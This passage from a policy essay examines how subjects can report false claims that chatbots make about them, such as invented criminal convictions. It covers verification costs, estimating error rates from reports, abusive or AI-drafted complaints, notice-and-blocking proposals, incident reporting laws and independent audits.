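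| Half of all errors reach their subjects | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | $60 | 82% |
| 60% of subjects who see an error report it | 300 | 100 | 3% | $40 | 93% |

The mass filing case is the most worrying, mainly because most of the accepted reports are now wrong, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. The money is a lesser concern. A provider that trained its model on these reports would teach it more falsehoods than corrections. To prevent this, the provider would need better evidence for each report, not just more reviewers.

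The cost of checking reports looks manageable for a large provider. At $30 each, checking 76,626 reports, the number of correction requests OpenAI received in 2024, would cost about $2.3 million. Checking 5.8 million, the number of complaints the CFPB received about credit and similar reports in 2025, would cost about $174 million.

The provider still can't work out its total errors from the reports alone. If T is the number of true reports, s the share of errors that subjects see and r the share of those they report, the total is

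N = T / (s × r)

If subjects see and report 1% of the errors about them, 100 true reports imply 10,000 errors. If they see and report 0.1%, the same 100 reports imply 100,000. The provider can count true reports, but it can't observe what share of errors subjects see, because it rarely knows whether an answer reached the person it describes. If reports double after a newspaper article about chatbot errors, the number of errors may not have increased.

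Reports are more useful for discovering types of error. If every type were equally likely to be reported, 100 true reports would have a 63% chance of including at least one example of a type that makes up 1% of all errors, and a 99% chance for a type that makes up 5%. But an error that appears only when landlords ask about criminal records could go unreported however common it is.

### Objections to relying on subjects

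One serious objection, already present in the example, is that subjects rarely see what AI systems produce about them. Other people can report some of these errors on the subject's behalf. A colleague alerted the doctor in Aachen, and customers told Wolf River Electric about the false claim of a lawsuit. A provider could also let readers flag serious claims about private people that they cannot verify. The landlord would not need to know whether Dana was convicted, only that the chatbot made the claim and offered no source. But he has little incentive to flag the claim if he already has another tenant.

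Some subjects will complain about statements that are true. About 17% of the delistings that Bertram and colleagues studied related to the requester's legal history, including crimes and wrongdoing. Google describes a Belgian request to remove five articles about someone sentenced to seven years for rape and sexual abuse. Because the articles existed, its reviewers were able to refuse the request for four of them and ask for more information about the fifth.

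A chatbot provider can use the same test and check whether a reliable source supports the claim. People with documented convictions would then gain nothing by denying them. The difficult cases are true claims with no accessible source, such as a conviction in a closed register. Suppressing these withholds information the landlord could use, but a chatbot that cannot support an accusation is a poor source for it, and he can ask Dana for an official extract.

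Checking who sent a report creates another problem, because people have to disclose more personal information to get false information about them removed from a system. OpenAI and Google both ask for proof of identity, though Google has not required a government-issued document.

The provider can reduce this burden by asking only for the proof that each remedy requires. It can confirm that an accusation against Dana has no source without seeing her passport, whether she or a stranger reports the problem. Before it changes her birth date or reveals anything further about her, it needs to verify that the request is hers. It could then check her identity document once and delete it.

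People with money or fame also report more easily. In the study by Bertram and colleagues, the 1,000 most active requesters, 0.2% of the total, made about 16% of the requests, and many of them were law firms and reputation management companies. A provider that prioritized by number of reports might spend a lot of effort on errors about Starbuck and very little on errors about tenants.

Yet the delisting figures also show that an inexpensive procedure can reach ordinary people. Private individuals have made about 91% of requests since January 2016, while politicians and government officials have made less than 2%. Providers could give private people priority, since someone like Dana lacks the large audience that Starbuck can use to correct a falsehood. Fixing the cause of an error that a famous person reports may also help people who have never complained.

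AI-written complaints may be the most urgent difficulty, because they are already arriving. The Law Society of Ireland reports that contacts with Ireland's Data Protection Commission rose 45% in 2025 and were 60% above the 2024 level in the first months of 2026. A commission representative attributed the increase, which regulators across Europe are also seeing, largely to people drafting complaints with language models. The figures cover all data protection matters and don't show how many complaints were unfounded.

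A complaint can be true even if a chatbot helped to write it. Some people who use one may have already had a good case but lacked the skill or confidence to put it in writing. But a language model can also turn a weak case into a long letter that cites all the right articles, and staff have to read the letter before they can tell that the case is weak.

A short form for reporting errors would help more than a ban on AI drafting. It could ask for the false sentence, a screenshot or link, the date and one piece of evidence, and have no field for legal argument. Software could group duplicates and compare the AI's answer with the pages it cites, while staff decided disputed cases. If the provider automated those decisions too, it would risk repeating the practice the CFPB alleges at Experian.

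Regulators have limited power to turn away people who abuse such rights, or to let companies turn them away. The Court of Justice held in *Brillen Rottler* that a company may refuse even a first request for access to personal data as excessive, but only in exceptional cases where the person intends to engineer an advantage. One sign of such intent is a pattern of requests to many companies followed by claims for compensation. Under that test, a subject who honestly wants to correct an invented criminal conviction would face little risk of refusal.

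### Whether providers train on these reports

OpenAI is the clearest known case of a provider that may fine-tune its model after confirming a subject's complaint. It did not tell the Canadian regulators how often it does this or whether correcting errors about one person improves the model's answers about others.

Providers use ordinary user feedback more widely, as with OpenAI's factuality test and Google's reviewers for Gemini. If a user reports that a chatbot gave the wrong capital for Australia, a reviewer can look it up. But a reviewer who receives Dana's complaint may have nothing to check it against, and could discard it for that reason.

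The safest lesson to train on may be the one that requires the least trust in the subject. If no source supports the conviction, engineers can teach the model not to accuse anyone of a crime without a supporting source. That lesson would still be good if Dana turned out to be lying, but teaching the model that Dana has a clean record would then be a mistake.

The provider should also keep some confirmed reports out of training and use them only for testing. Otherwise the provider may see that the new model answers correctly about the people who complained and assume the model has become more reliable about everyone else.

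### Proposals for better channels

In *Large Libel Models?*, Eugene Volokh proposes "notice and blocking." Once a company learns that its system is producing a specific false and defamatory statement about someone, it would have to take reasonable steps to block that statement or risk liability. This rule suits the first use of a report well, since it doesn't require the company to prevent every error in advance or retrain a model. It would have covered the life sentence repeatedly attributed to Keene.

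The proposal needs a rule for deciding which notices to believe, and credit law and C-460/20 suggest one. If the provider can find no source for a damaging claim, the subject's notice should be enough, much as a credit bureau must delete an entry it can't verify. If a source does support the claim, the subject should have to show that the source is manifestly wrong. This would protect Dana without letting a convicted fraudster remove accurate reports of a trial. A deadline would also help, perhaps 30 days for most claims and much less for an accusation of a serious crime, because a landlord won't keep a flat empty for a month.

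California already has something close to the first half of this rule. Under its privacy regulations, a consumer's word may be enough to establish that information is inaccurate if the company is not the source of the information and has no documents to support it. Revisions in force since January 2026 also make it relevant whether the company took steps to keep corrected information from reverting. Under state law, AI systems can contain personal information, but it is unclear whether an answer a model invents on request counts as information the company "maintains".

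*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal threats, and infrastructure for passing a report to every provider it might concern. Sharing reports between providers could be useful in cases like Jonathan Turley's, where ChatGPT stopped writing his name but other products built on OpenAI's models still could.

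The scheme is designed mainly for researchers, who can record the version of a system and the steps that reproduce a fault. Dana may have only a screenshot. Sharing her report would also send the accusation to companies whose systems had never produced it. A shared report could instead describe the fault without naming her, for example by saying that the system attributes offenders' convictions to tenants with the same name.

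Public incident databases have a similar weakness. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, collects cases largely from news reports. It shows what kinds of failure have happened, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often, because most private subjects' cases never make the news. A public entry also repeats the accusation under the subject's name, unless the editors leave the name out.

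From 2026, SB 53, a California law on advanced AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and lets members of the public report them too. The law defines these incidents around catastrophic risks, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so they do not include an invented conviction, even if someone loses a flat because of it.

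A right to find out what a system produces about them would help subjects know what to report. Americans can already get free copies of their credit reports. Similarly, a chatbot provider could run standard questions about a person's name, work and criminal record and send that person the answers. Staufer and Morehouse's tool shows that this is technically possible, though it tested short completions rather than the full answers a landlord would read.

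Because answers vary, the provider would have to run each question many times. Twenty runs have an 88% chance of revealing a falsehood that appears in one answer in ten, but only an 18% chance if it appears in one in a hundred. The provider should also let people run the test without accepting an arbitration clause.

Worried people would use this right most, so it would not yield a reliable error rate. To get one, a regulator could require large providers to pay for an annual independent audit of what their systems say about randomly chosen subjects, and publish the results.

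An audit could also make ordinary reports more useful for oversight. If an audit found that a system gave about 10,000 false answers in a year, and subjects sent 100 true reports that year, the regulator would know that roughly 1% of errors led to a report. A rise to 150 true reports the following year would suggest about 15,000 errors, provided that people had not become more likely to report errors. The regulator would need another audit to check this.
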